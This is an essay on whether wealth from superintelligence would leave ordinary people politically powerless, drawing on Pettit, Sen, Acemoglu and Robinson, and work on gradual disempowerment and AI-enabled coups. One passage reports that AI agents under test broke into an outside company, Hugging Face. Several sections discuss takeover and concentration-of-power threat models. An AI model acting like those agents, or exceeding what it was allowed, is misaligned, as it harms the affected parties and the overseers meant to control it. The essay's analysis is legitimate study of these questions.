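# Whether prosperity from superintelligence would preserve human agency or entrench its owners' control

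## Prosperity, agency and control: what the question asks

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. It does not exist yet, but several of the people building AI expect it within a few years and expect it to make the world far richer. People who accept both forecasts still disagree about who would be in control. Ordinary people might keep a say over how they live and who governs them, or the important decisions might stay with the few who own or direct the AI.

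The disagreement is easier to see in a hypothetical household that used to earn 60,000 dollars a year from two jobs. AI systems now do both jobs, and the household receives 180,000 dollars a year in dividends from the company whose systems do the work. It has a better house, good doctors and a lot of free time. The company's directors set the dividend every January. The household can write to them about the amount, but it cannot vote for or against them or challenge the amount in court. It also cannot strike, because it no longer does any work that the company needs.

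Nearly everyone would take this over the 60,000 dollars, at least with some assurance that the money will keep arriving. It is harder to say what the family has given up and how much such an assurance is worth, partly because the ordinary words don't distinguish between several different things.

### Terms that come apart

Prosperity means the goods, services and free time that a person can obtain, including those, such as health care, that abundance would make cheap. Personal agency is a person's ability to choose how to live and to refuse what others want of them. Political agency is people's collective ability to change the rules and remove those in charge. A control right is the right to decide how to use an asset, as distinct from the right to its income.

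The household has gained prosperity and almost certainly some personal agency, since nobody with $180,000 a year has to put up with a bullying boss, but it has no political agency over the dividend. Other combinations are possible. A nurse who gets the vote in the same year that her rent doubles can help to throw out a government but can no longer afford to quit her job. Someone who inherits a fortune in a country that has just closed its parliament can live more or less as she likes but has lost her part in making the law. A man who hands his diary, diet and friendships over to an AI adviser that runs them well is richer and healthier as a result and still votes, but he has mostly stopped choosing how to live.

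Income and control are just as easy to separate, and company law routinely allows it. A holder of non-voting shares receives dividends but cannot vote on the directors who declare them. A trustee may decide how to use a fortune without being entitled to any of it. The household, like the non-voting shareholder, receives income without control, but unlike the shareholder, it cannot sell its claim to that income.

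This literature also often uses the term AGI, or artificial general intelligence, for AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work that people do for pay. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) use a testable definition, which is performance at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. That is a lower bar than superintelligence, but AI that met it would be enough to end both of the household's jobs if they were desk jobs.

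### The hopeful view

In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argues that human progress has long been limited by a shortage of ideas and of the energy to carry them out. He expects both to become abundant in the 2030s, after which people could in theory have anything else, given good governance. He grants that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but argues that the world will get rich so quickly that it can consider policies it never could before, and that many small changes will add up to a new social contract. He does not say who the parties to this contract would be or what the public would have to offer.

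Mark Zuckerberg, who founded and runs Meta, puts power ahead of money. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025) he writes that abundance will probably matter less than everyone having an AI of their own that helps them achieve their goals. He sets this against unnamed rivals who would automate all valuable work and leave humanity to live on "a dole of its output". (The household above is on exactly such a dole, if a generous one.)

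He made the argument at length a year later, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026). He argues that no single system could be benevolent to everyone, because people's values conflict, and that hoping an absolute power will provide for humanity out of kindness has a poor historical record. He concludes that safety has to come from a balance of power, achieved by giving everyone a superintelligent agent so that billions of people direct agents that check each other. He gives the example of a lawsuit in which one side alone has a superintelligent lawyer and so might win a case it deserved to lose. He argues that justice would be fairer than it is now if everyone had such a lawyer, since litigants today are often so unequal in skill and resources.

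The illustration works only if the lawyers are about equally good. Meta plans a free version for billions of people and an auction for those who want to pay for more computing power. Zuckerberg answers the concern about criminals by saying that the police and the army will have more compute and so get more intelligence out of the same models. By the same reasoning, a landlord with more compute than a tenant would get a better lawyer. The argument still partly holds, because a tenant with any superintelligent lawyer would spot an illegal clause in the lease, which is a real gain in personal agency. But in a contest such as a trial or an election campaign, the advantage depends on how much compute each side has relative to the other, and giving everyone the same model does not correct an imbalance.

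Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is more guarded in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He expects better health, education and quality of life to favour democracy, as they have to some extent in the past. He also imagines dissidents carrying an AI as good at undermining dictators as Srđa Popović, who helped to topple the Milošević government in Serbia. Yet he sees "no strong reason" to think that AI will advance democracy the way he thinks it will advance health, because propagandists and secret policemen can use it too. He suspects that a large universal basic income (a regular, unconditional payment to everybody) would be only a small part of the economic solution. The three men more or less predict abundance, but they recommend widely shared power rather than predict it, and Amodei thinks people will have to fight for it.

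### The worried view

Those who worry about control assume the abundance will come. They argue that governments and employers listen to ordinary people partly because they need their work and the taxes on it. A state or company that can get everything from machines has less reason to listen, however much money it gives people. Amodei agrees in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), published a little over a year after his hopeful essay. He thinks democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the population, and that without this need the implicit social contract may stop working. Other writers have developed the idea under the names of gradual disempowerment (people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them there, without anyone seizing power) and the intelligence curse, an analogy with states that live off oil. MacAskill and Moorhouse also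 fear a more abrupt takeover by whichever humans control superintelligence, though they think it could bring enough abundance to give everyone a lifestyle that today's billionaires would envy.

### Why control could matter to people who have enough

Suppose the owners of superintelligence do entrench their control, but in the mildest form. The household receives every payment, the directors are decent people, and the dividend rises every year. It is fair to ask what would be wrong with this arrangement.

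The best-known answer comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997). He considers a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes. If freedom means only that nobody interferes with you, this slave is free for as long as his master leaves him alone, and Pettit rejects any account of freedom with that result. The master could interfere at any time, and nobody could stop him. A slave who knows this will watch his master's moods, flatter him and keep unwelcome opinions to himself. Pettit says the slave lacks non-domination, which means freedom from subjection to another's unchecked power, even when the holder uses it kindly.

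On this view, neither the size of the dividend nor the character of the directors causes the household's trouble. If a law fixed the dividend at the same 180,000 dollars and the recipients could vote out the people able to change that law, the household would receive the same money but would no longer be dominated, or would be dominated much less, since a majority can dominate too.

Some arrangements that appear to give users power also fail Pettit's test. Meta would train and run the personal agent and offer it free, so people could use it, but the company would keep the right to control it, including the ability to alter or withdraw it. Zuckerberg promises a private mode that even Meta cannot look into, which would rule out one kind of interference. He also writes that nobody, himself included, should be the sole decision-maker on how to deploy superintelligence, and he is giving Meta's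 board the power to approve the safety criteria for new models, while acknowledging that Meta is a founder-controlled company. None of these measures gives users their own way to check Meta's control.

Amodei describes a similar case in which an AI watches people constantly and tells them exactly what to do and say, so that they lead a "good" life without freedom or any pride of accomplishment. Someone could object to this constant interference without sharing Pettit's theory. The slave with the kind master is the harder case because his master does not interfere with him.

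The economist Amartya Sen reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), he judges people's well-being by their capabilities, meaning the range of lives actually open to them, and treats income as one means among several. A rich man who fasts may eat as little as a poor man who starves, but the rich man could choose to eat. Sen values taking part in political decisions both in itself and for its results. On his account, then, the household has made large gains and suffered one loss, and the gains could outweigh the loss. Pettit's view leaves less room for that trade-off because it makes non-domination the goal of politics.

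Amodei takes the same side, at least on personal agency. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he writes that people who lose their jobs to AI need someone to provide for them, but that they also need meaning, purpose and agency, which he calls ultimately more important. He doesn't think policy can meet this second need directly, though it can buy time.

Welfarists disagree with all of them. They think that all that ultimately matters is how well people's lives go for them, and that control is only a means to that. If the household's life goes better and keeps doing so, it has lost nothing worth having. Welfarists can also explain why the kind master troubles us. Real slave-owners could turn cruel at any moment, many did, and we can't forget that when we read the example. If the kindness were certain, for life and for the children's lives, the intuition may well get weaker. People also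 don't ordinarily behave as though control were precious. Small shareholders throw away their ballot papers, and patients who trust a surgeon don't ask for a vote on the incision.

The patient did choose the surgeon, though, and can leave, and this is roughly where the argument gets stuck.

A welfarist, who holds that only well-being counts, can still accept much of the case for giving people control. Somebody has to judge what makes a life go well, and Zuckerberg's point that there is no single objective answer is a reason to let people judge for themselves. Asking the household whether it feels satisfied is a poor substitute because, as Sen has long argued, people adjust their desires to what they can get. Sen also observed that no functioning democracy has suffered a major famine, since rulers who must face voters and newspapers have a reason to act in time. Pettit would still reject a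 guarantee of comfort that nobody could ever break, while a welfarist would take it, but no one has yet been in a position to offer one.

### The assumption of obedient AI

Asking whether the owners of superintelligence would entrench their control assumes that they would have control to begin with, meaning that AI does what its operators want. If that assumption is false, the household cannot rely on the directors' promises, whatever the directors intend, and it hardly matters who owns the shares.

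Obedience to operators is less than most of these writers mean by alignment, the field's word for getting AI to pursue the right goals. Altman wants systems that act on what "we collectively really want" over the long term. He puts that step first, and only then the work of making superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated. Zuckerberg wants each agent to share the goals of its own user. An AI that simply obeys whoever runs it could pay the dividend or stop it with equal skill. MacAskill and Moorhouse accordingly reject the common view that everything hangs on alignment and that aligned AI would then solve the remaining problems. Some arrangements, such as agreements to share power, are in their view feasible only if people work on them beforehand. (Afterwards, whoever had come out ahead would have little reason to sign.)

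Zuckerberg argues that people will not adopt agents they do not trust, so if billions of people are using and scrutinising them, the companies must have solved alignment to individuals' interests. This seems too quick. Altman's own example of misaligned AI is the social media feed, which is widely used and keeps people scrolling by exploiting their short-term preferences at the expense of their long-term ones. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, rejects Meta's whole direction. He told Fortune (2026) that it leads to "human replacement and disempowerment", and he wants governments to arrange a pause and steer developers towards controllable tools.

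Amodei reports that in four years models have gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, with similar gains in mathematics, biology and law. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted him in January as expecting AI that is better than humans at essentially everything within a few years if progress keeps its pace, "which is not certain". Zuckerberg made much the same forecast in August. Both men run companies that sell AI. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Altman was already thinking about what comes after superintelligence. Earlier that month, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. The owner of a system that behaves like that does not yet control it in the sense the question requires.

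## Why people could grow richer and lose power

Suppose AI companies fix this, and their systems reliably do what their operators tell them to. The household living on its dividend then faces directors who command obedient machines and need nothing from it. The argument that people in this position would lose power even while they got richer runs roughly like this:

1. Rulers and owners have always needed many other people, as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
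2. People could withhold their work, money or obedience, and this gave them leverage.
3. Sufficiently capable AI could do nearly everything that rulers and owners needed people for.
4. Rulers and owners might go on being generous, but nobody could make them.
5. Prosperity would calm the discontent that used to force concessions, so few people would object while objecting still worked.

The argument goes through without the last step, which just makes things worse. Critics have replies to all five.

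### What people could withhold

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people keep institutions working in their interest partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and boycotting. The economy and the state also depend on people's everyday work and cooperation, so an institution that treats them badly enough eventually breaks down. The researchers suspect that this dependence may matter more than the deliberate acts, and that we underrate it because no society has ever been without it. Drawing on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, they argue that states that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and widen political rights. Even routine taxation relies on most people paying without being forced. Dictators have more freedom, but they still need people to staff the secret police.

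In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine give the example of Silicon Valley technology companies that have offered their engineers stock options, free meals and a laundry service. A laundry service adds very little to revenue, but engineers were scarce and could leave for a rival with better perks. People also have some leverage as customers, since consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, but most of them earn that money by working.

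In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?*, the economist Tyler Cowen doubts that humans ever had much control to lose. He also points out that, with or without AI, an individual has always had almost no bargaining power against a society that united against them. Societies hardly ever unite in this way, except against extreme criminals, and Cowen thinks this keeps everyone else safe.

A lone individual has little power, so the argument has to be about groups. One tram driver who stays at home achieves nothing, but all the tram drivers in a city acting together can usually get a meeting with the mayor. Employers, shops and landlords don't gang up on the one driver, partly because each of them gains by dealing with him. If employers agreed to shut him out, any employer who broke the agreement would get a tram driver. Their rivalry protects him less if he has no work to sell and lives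 on a single payment from a single company. Shops will still compete for his money, but only as long as the company keeps paying him.

### Why a frightened elite gives away the vote

Leverage can be temporary, so it matters whether people can use it to gain something that lasts. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to people who would predictably use it to tax them because they feared revolution and could not prevent it by promising future payments. A frightened ruler can hand out money, but he can stop once the threat passes. This is a commitment problem, meaning that a promise is not credible because the person making it can later break it without consequence. Extending the vote solves the problem by letting the majority set taxes even when there is no unrest.

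In an invented example, poor people in some country each get 20 a year if the ruler gives them nothing, and 50 in a year when he pays them transfers. If they revolt, they get 35 a year from then on, because the fighting destroys part of what they seize. Under democracy they would get 45. Revolt is possible only in a fraction q of years, perhaps when the harvest fails or the army is abroad. The ruler pays transfers only in those years, because in the others he has nothing to fear. Over the long run, the poor each average 20 + 30q a year.

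| Fraction of years in which revolt is possible (q) | Average income with the ruler's transfers (20 + 30q) | Average income after a revolt | What the ruler has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 38 | 35 | Pay transfers in the dangerous years |
| 0.2 | 26 | 35 | Extend the vote |
| 0 | 20 | Revolt is impossible | Nothing |

Transfers and a revolt are worth the same to people when q is 0.5. When q is 0.6, the transfers are worth more, so the ruler can keep his power by paying people whenever a revolt threatens. When q is 0.2, patient people will revolt even if he offers the full 50 this year, because they expect the payments to stop once the danger has passed. He would lose everything in a revolution, so he grants them the vote, which is worth 45 every year and is enough to prevent one. When q is 0, he doesn't have to concede anything.

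Oddly, then, poor people who can often threaten the ruler are less likely to get the vote than those who rarely can. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why it was Germany, with the most developed socialist party of its time, that set up a welfare state in the nineteenth century. A good year under the ruler brings the poor 50 and the vote brings them only 45, but with the vote the money keeps coming.

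The original model has more moving parts. More than half the population is poor, and a revolt always succeeds, but it destroys a share 1 − μ of the country's capital. The value of μ varies at random, so that in a fraction q of periods it is high enough to make revolt worthwhile and in the rest it is zero. After a revolt each poor person gets μAH/λ per period, where AH is total output and λ is the poor share of the population. Taxes have a ceiling of (A − B)/A, because people who faced a higher rate would shift their capital into untaxed production at home, which yields B per unit instead of A. Acemoglu and Robinson then derive a single threshold, q*, below which even the largest transfers the ruler can make will not prevent a revolt. (In their version democracy redistributes exactly as much each year as the ruler could at most. The example puts the vote a little lower to separate how much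 people get from how reliably they get it.)

Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) issued a correction to the paper. According to *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), a comment in the *Journal of Politics*, the correction concerns Proposition 1, the formal statement of when the elite extends the vote instead of offering transfers. The example above illustrates the reasoning about promises but does not replace the corrected theorem.

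It is also unclear how much fear of revolution drove elites to extend the vote. They might have done so because Enlightenment ideas changed their values, because rival factions wanted new supporters, or because the middle class pushed for it. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that all of these probably contributed, especially to votes for women, but they consider the threat of revolution the main cause in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* points to 1848, when revolutions in France and parts of Germany preceded democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands. This fits the theory, but ideas spread across borders as easily as fear does, so they could also explain the reforms. If values and elite rivalry explain more of the expansion of the vote, people would lose less power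 when elites no longer need them.

### Whether AI would end the need for people

In the example, a small q leads to a very different result from a q of zero. Rulers gave away lasting power even when the threat of revolt was rare, but they can keep it if there is no threat. Kulveit and colleagues and Drago and Laine all think AI could remove both the threat of revolt and ordinary economic leverage, but they give rather different accounts of what happens next.

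Drago and Laine argue that powerful actors (states, companies and large bureaucracies) look after people who bring them money or affect their hold on power. Corporate taxes made up only 11.5 per cent of the average revenue of states in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022. Much of the rest depends on what people earn and spend, so governments lose revenue when people are sick or badly educated. If taxes on AI companies paid for nearly everything, poor health and education would barely reduce that revenue. Drago and Laine call the resulting loss of interest in people the intelligence curse, after the misfortunes of rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource such as oil and tax their people little. They expect AI to be worse than oil because oil runs out and people are needed to extract it.

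A common objection is that people will always want humans for some jobs, as when parents insist on a human teacher. Drago and Laine reply that teachers' jobs depend on someone wanting to fund the school, and a state that no longer profits from educated workers has less reason to do so.

They expect that, by default, most people will be unable to support themselves and will depend at best on charity, rather than being powerless but comfortable. The household with the 180,000-dollar dividend better fits what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. People remain wealthy in absolute terms, perhaps through shares or a basic income, and GDP soars, but they lose influence over what the economy does, and this loss is hard to see in the good figures. In the harsher version, which Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and even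 necessities become unaffordable.

The two accounts also disagree about who ends up in control. Drago and Laine think the people who own the AI and run the states will, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues think those people may lose power too, without anyone seizing it. A firm that keeps humans in charge of every decision loses business to one that doesn't, ministries come under similar pressure from foreign rivals, and eventually ministers sign laws they can't understand. Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to culture, where AI could come to write most of what people read and watch. They think losses in one area would spread to the others. For example, a company that has grown rich on automation can spend the money lobbying for more of it. Kulveit and colleagues, who also published a peer-reviewed version at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, regard the end of this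 process as an existential catastrophe. If they are right, the owners' control would be temporary, and eventually nobody would be in charge.

They also disagree about remedies. Drago and Laine think well-governed states can escape the curse, though probably only if they are democracies. They also think people should build technology that keeps humans economically relevant. Kulveit and colleagues are more pessimistic about redistribution. They argue that a state gains power over people when it hands out AI wealth to them and they no longer fund it, so taxing the companies just moves people's dependence from the companies to the state. Their suggestions include faster and more robust democratic procedures and limits on what AI systems may own, but they say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan.

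Cowen's other objections apply to this step. He expects AI to be fairly decentralised, with plenty of human owners, because people were already cloning the model of the Chinese company DeepSeek very cheaply. He sees no reason why Chinese and American AIs would collude against humanity, when even "the evil rich people" rarely collude across borders. He therefore thinks "checks and balances forever" is the much more likely outcome.

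People could lose power without any collusion among the owners of AI. Mill owners did not have to conspire to replace hand weavers, because each bought looms in response to the others buying them. Cowen's point about ownership is a stronger objection. Someone who owns shares in many competing AI businesses doesn't depend on any one board of directors, and if most people were in that position, much of the worry about losing power would go away. But cheap copies of a model won't give most people that kind of ownership, since running a model on a large scale takes a lot of chips and electricity.

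### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments are restrained by their need for people to enforce their orders. A general who wants to clear a square by force needs several hundred people to cooperate, some of whom may have relatives in the crowd. A government cannot antagonise its police and army too much, or the part of the population they come from, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while someone else did. Individual soldiers can also refuse particular orders, and officials can quietly obstruct them by losing a file. Researchers at Forethought, who study the transition to advanced AI, have developed the point in their work on AI-enabled coups. Their broad worry is that taking and holding power has always required many people's cooperation, and that AI systems loyal to a small group could replace that cooperation.

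Drago and Laine borrow a historical example from the political scientists MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze made excellent weapons but was scarce, so rulers could equip only a small elite of charioteers, who dominated the battlefield and much else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of infantry, and power and wealth spread more widely. An army of machines could reverse that because it would need very few people. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how this might happen without anyone wanting tyranny. Military planners compare human operators with faster and possibly cheaper machines, and begin to see keeping the humans as irresponsible. The paper also raises the question of whether AI systems in control of dangerous weapons could leave room for human disobedience.

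Soldiers who can refuse to shoot protesters can also refuse to obey an elected government, and soldiers carry out most coups. Kulveit and colleagues accept that a state run largely by AI might have less crime and less petty corruption. Designers could also build military AI that refuses illegal orders, or that carries out serious orders only when several people in different offices approve. Such a system might be more dependable than a frightened conscript. But somebody has to decide which orders it treats as illegal. A ruler who controls its training can change that overnight, and nobody can change the judgment of a hundred thousand conscripts that quickly. The safeguard would therefore work only if people outside the ruler's control could inspect the system and block changes to it.

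### A ruler who pays 60

Suppose q is zero, and the ruler pays everyone 60 a year anyway because he is kind or likes being popular. Poor people get more than they would under democracy. Some years later his son takes over and stops the payment, which leaves them with 20. They can't revolt, they have no vote, and they can't strike because they have no jobs.

Whether they were right to be content depends partly on how long the money lasts. If the ruling family pays people 60 in five years out of eight and they are left with 20 in the other three, the average is 45, the same as under democracy. Anyone who cares only about the average and expects the family to do better than that should prefer its rule. Someone who agrees with Pettit that living at another's mercy is bad in itself would want the vote even if the family were more likely to keep paying. Drago and Laine raise a practical worry about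 "the long-run stability of any arrangement where you have no power".

The ruler could sign a law that fixes the payment, but a law helps only if somebody would enforce it against him. Promises made to an elite have the same commitment problem, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) explains in its background paper for the economics prize that Acemoglu and Robinson shared that year. Reformers may offer to compensate an elite that steps down peacefully, but the elite has little reason to believe them because it cannot collect once it has lost power. The owners of AI might refuse to share control for this reason, even on terms that would leave everybody better off.

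Séb Krier, who works on AI policy, objects that law and democracy do not merely reflect who owns capital. Elected governments regularly tax and regulate companies against their owners' wishes, and courts enforce the claims of people who couldn't enforce them on their own. *How to Count AIs* (2026), an article on legal liability for AI agents, similarly answers worries about disempowerment by saying that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

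Pensions are probably the best evidence that governments will provide for people they do not need. Rich democracies already make large transfers to people who do not work, above all to the retired. A pensioner cannot strike, will never serve in the army and usually costs the treasury more than she pays in. Governments still support her because she and her children vote.

Pensioners show that people can be of no economic use to a government and still command an income from it, provided that elections decide who governs. In the example, they live in the democracy that pays 45, not under the ruler who pays 60. A worried reader might object that pensioners depend on the leverage of workers, whom the state needs and who support pensions because their parents are old and they expect to be old themselves. No one has yet seen a democracy in which hardly anybody works. The objection is fair but not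 decisive, since a government that taxed machines would at least not have to take the money from anyone's wages.

Most of the disagreement is about that proviso. Kulveit and colleagues imagine elections continuing while politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the law currently is. *Polarization by Design* (2025) examines a more deliberate process, in which elites need majority approval and so have a reason to shape what the majority wants. AI makes this kind of persuasion cheaper. In the paper's model, a single ruling elite does best by polarising society, whereas elites that alternate in power may prefer to foster cohesion, because the next government can easily win back a divided public. Real voters may be harder to sway than the model assumes.

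Acemoglu and Robinson (2001), in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, also drop their earlier assumption that the vote, once granted, cannot be revoked. Because democracy redistributes, it gives the elite a motive for a coup, and highly unequal countries are less likely to remain democratic. An elite with loyal machines might also find a coup easier. However, Drago and Laine cite a finding that states which were already fairly democratic when they discovered oil avoided the democratic decline that most others suffered, which suggests that institutions may survive if they are strong beforehand.

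Jedlička (2026) gives the sociological version of Krier's objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He complains that writers such as Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, so in their accounts society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight about it, though he doesn't claim that the public would win. The upheaval could start before advanced AI arrives, because the expectation of it could be enough to cause upheaval, just as a rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail. He calls this a social singularity.

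His point about timing helps the hopeful side more than he says. People who mobilise because of a forecast do so while they are still workers, taxpayers and soldiers. In the example, a threat that has become rare but has not vanished is the kind that wins people the vote. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses similar reasoning to urge governments to tax AI before they lose all incentive to do so.

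### Comfort and protest

People may not organise politically if their lives are getting better every year. A household whose income has just tripled is unlikely to spend its Saturdays at meetings about who appoints the directors. By the time the directors cut the dividend, the unions and local parties that might have organised a response could have only a few elderly members left. Scholars of oil states have long described a similar pattern, in which rulers use generous welfare to pacify the population.

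The Acemoglu-Robinson model gives this step only partial support. If cheap AI-made goods raised the incomes of the poor from 20 to 40 without any transfers, and nothing else changed, the poor would have no reason to start a revolt that brought them 35. But there would also be far more to seize, so a revolt would bring them more. In the model, revolt becomes more attractive as inequality rises, so if the owners' wealth grew faster than everyone else's, the model would predict more unrest. Acemoglu and Robinson assume, though, that an extra unit of income is worth the same to a rich person as to a poor one. Real people with a good house and good doctors are probably less willing to risk their lives in a revolt, and the argument relies on that caution.

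Modernisation theory, an older school of thought that the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences traces to the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset, draws the opposite conclusion about public contentment. It holds that growing wealth brings education, a larger middle class and milder conflict over inequality, all of which favour democracy. An elite risks less by sharing power with a contented majority. But much depends on how the middle class earns its income. Doctors, engineers and civil servants had leverage because other people needed their skills, and a middle class living on dividends would lack that leverage even if it were just as wealthy. Even so, comfort seems much less dangerous to people who secured their rights before they got rich than to people who hoped to secure them afterwards.

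AI could also make citizens harder to ignore. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that would faithfully represent a person's interests and keep pace with the systems around them, along with tools for forecasting and collective bargaining. A delegate might read a two-thousand-page bill overnight, find the clause that lets the directors cut the dividend, and put the household in touch with a million others who stand to lose. Acemoglu and Robinson mention but set aside the problem that each person may stay at home because he expects everyone else to, and delegates would help with this. But the state could use AI to find the organisers first. Much also depends on whose system is stronger, as with Zuckerberg's superintelligent lawyers.

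Drago and Laine are hopeful about coordination tools but doubt the tools will arrive in time, because they expect AI to replace workers before it transforms institutions. A delegate is also of limited use to someone who has nothing left to withhold, though it is much more useful to someone who can vote.

### The case for leaving control in few hands

Some people accept most of this argument but still think concentrated control may be the least bad option, given the dangers of giving powerful AI to nearly everyone. Unlike a rifle, a system that can design new weapons or a better version of itself puts no obvious limit on the harm its owner could do. If attacking is easier than defending, a single malicious owner among billions could cause a catastrophe. Preventing that might require constant surveillance of everybody's computers and workshops, and whoever ran the surveillance would hold the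 kind of concentrated power that sharing AI was meant to prevent.

They also think an absolute ruler with a loyal superintelligence would be better than the tyrants of the past, who feared their rivals, wanted other people's land and labour, and heard what their frightened advisers thought they wanted to hear. The new ruler would have no serious rivals and no need for anyone's labour, and he could get honest advice whenever he asked for it. He could make everyone rich at almost no cost. Since most people wish others at least mildly well, a fairly ordinary ruler might be good enough, and might become wiser with time and security. A small group would be even safer than a single ruler.

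This argument challenges a basic assumption of Acemoglu and Robinson's model, that the elite always prefers to keep more for itself. A ruler who stops paying 60 saves 40 per person, but the saving gives him a reason to stop only if he would notice the money.

Drago and Laine reply that greed and rivalry have no natural limit. The owners may want to colonise Mars, or may fear another country's machines, and payments to households would then compete with other spending. If the ruler is corrupt, or a succession goes wrong, nobody has any recourse. Drago and Laine call seeking power for the good of others and then using it for oneself "one of the most prototypical human failures". The contest for such a position might also favour ruthless people over ordinary ones. Even a ruler who does not care about the money could stop paying a household that criticised him.

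The case for concentrating control is most persuasive for weapons. It supports restricting who may run the most dangerous systems, but gives little reason to leave those people unchecked. Someone can hold the only copy of a system without having the right to decide alone what it does. In several countries with nuclear weapons, only a handful of people can order a launch, but voters can still remove the leader.

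## Incomes and ownership when machines can do all the work

The directors can ignore the household because they do not need its work. Economists have tried to estimate how much owners would still need people's work if machines could do all of it, and what would happen to pay. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel started much of the recent argument with *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). They forecast that practically all income will go to the owners of machines, and they think nearly everything will eventually belong to the people who are richest when the change comes, or to their heirs.

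They assume that machines can make every good, or a close substitute for it, without human help, and that such machines become plentiful. People might still work, and might earn a lot. They also assume that property rights survive, that the rich keep saving more than the poor and earning better returns, and that no government redistributes wealth on a large scale. They don't predict when AI will advance this far.

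### Hammers and hands

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and invest better. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. A third hammer isn't much use to a worker with two hands, so as people accumulate hammers, each new one earns less and labor becomes more valuable. They compare this to a desert where a few people own all the wells. If the owners keep digging until the desert is a swamp, they have far more water to sell but make less money from it, and everybody else gains.

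A robot can work without a human operator, so a thousandth robot can still bring in income when a thousandth hammer would be useless without a worker to use it. Trammell and Patel conclude that Piketty will be right in the future that accumulating capital increases inequality.

The disagreement is about the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily machines replace workers. If wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using 20 per cent more machinery per worker, the elasticity is about 2. More machines lower the labour share, the part of national income paid for work, when the elasticity is above 1, and raise it when the elasticity is below 1. Most estimates from past data are below 1. Trammell and Patel accept these estimates but don't expect the elasticity to stay below 1.

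### A thousand times more capital

A standard formula shows what would follow. Let K be the amount of capital (everything productive apart from labour), L the amount of labour and Y total output:

Y = (0.4K^r + 0.6L^r)^(1/r)

The elasticity equals 1/(1 − r). If firms compete, the wage equals what one more unit of labour adds to output, which is 0.6(Y/L)^(1 − r). K and L both start at 1, so output starts at 1, the wage at 0.6 and the labour share at 60 per cent.

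Now let capital grow 1,000-fold while the number of workers stays the same. If r is 1/3, K^r is 10 and the bracket comes to 4 + 0.6 = 4.6. Output is 4.6 cubed, or about 97. The wage is 0.6 × 4.6², or 12.7, which is 21 times what it was. But labour contributes only 0.6 of the 4.6 in the bracket, so its share of income is 13 per cent.

The last two columns of the table show how much of their income the owners would lose if everybody stopped working. The loss is what the owners keep after paying wages minus what the machines would produce alone.

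| Elasticity | Output | Wage | Labour share | Owners' loss in a general strike, at the start | Owners' loss with 1,000 times the capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 (r = 1/3) | 97 times | 21 times | 13% | 84% | 24% |
| 3 (r = 2/3) | 259 times | 6 times | 1.5% | 37% | 0.7% |
| Perfect substitutes (r = 1) | 401 times | No change | 0.15% | 0% | 0% |

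A household that earned 60,000 dollars from its two jobs now earns about 1.27 million in the second row and about 380,000 in the third. Both are large rises, and the household has kept its jobs, unlike the one that lives on a dividend. Yet with an elasticity of 3, workers would have almost no bargaining power despite earning six times as much as before, because all the workers in the country acting together could reduce the owners' income by less than one per cent.

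A real strike would probably hurt more than the formula implies, at least for the first few weeks, because a factory designed around people can't quickly switch to running without them. The formula assumes firms have had time to adapt. It also treats all workers alike, although a few thousand people who maintain power lines might have far more leverage than all other workers combined.

Wages can rise while labor's share of output falls because output grows so much faster than pay. In a later essay, *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Trammell (2026) compares this to Italy's place in the world economy. The rest of the world earns far more in total than Italians do, but Italians earn higher wages than they would if they were the only people on Earth. He also thinks wages could fall to zero in some circumstances. Under the formula, workers do well as long as machines are imperfect substitutes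 for them, and they gain nothing only when the two are interchangeable.

### Who would own the machines

A falling labour share would not make incomes unequal if everyone owned an equal part of the machines, but ownership is very unequal. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everybody has the same and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The richest 1 per cent of households own 54 per cent of those shares, and the poorer half own 1 per cent.

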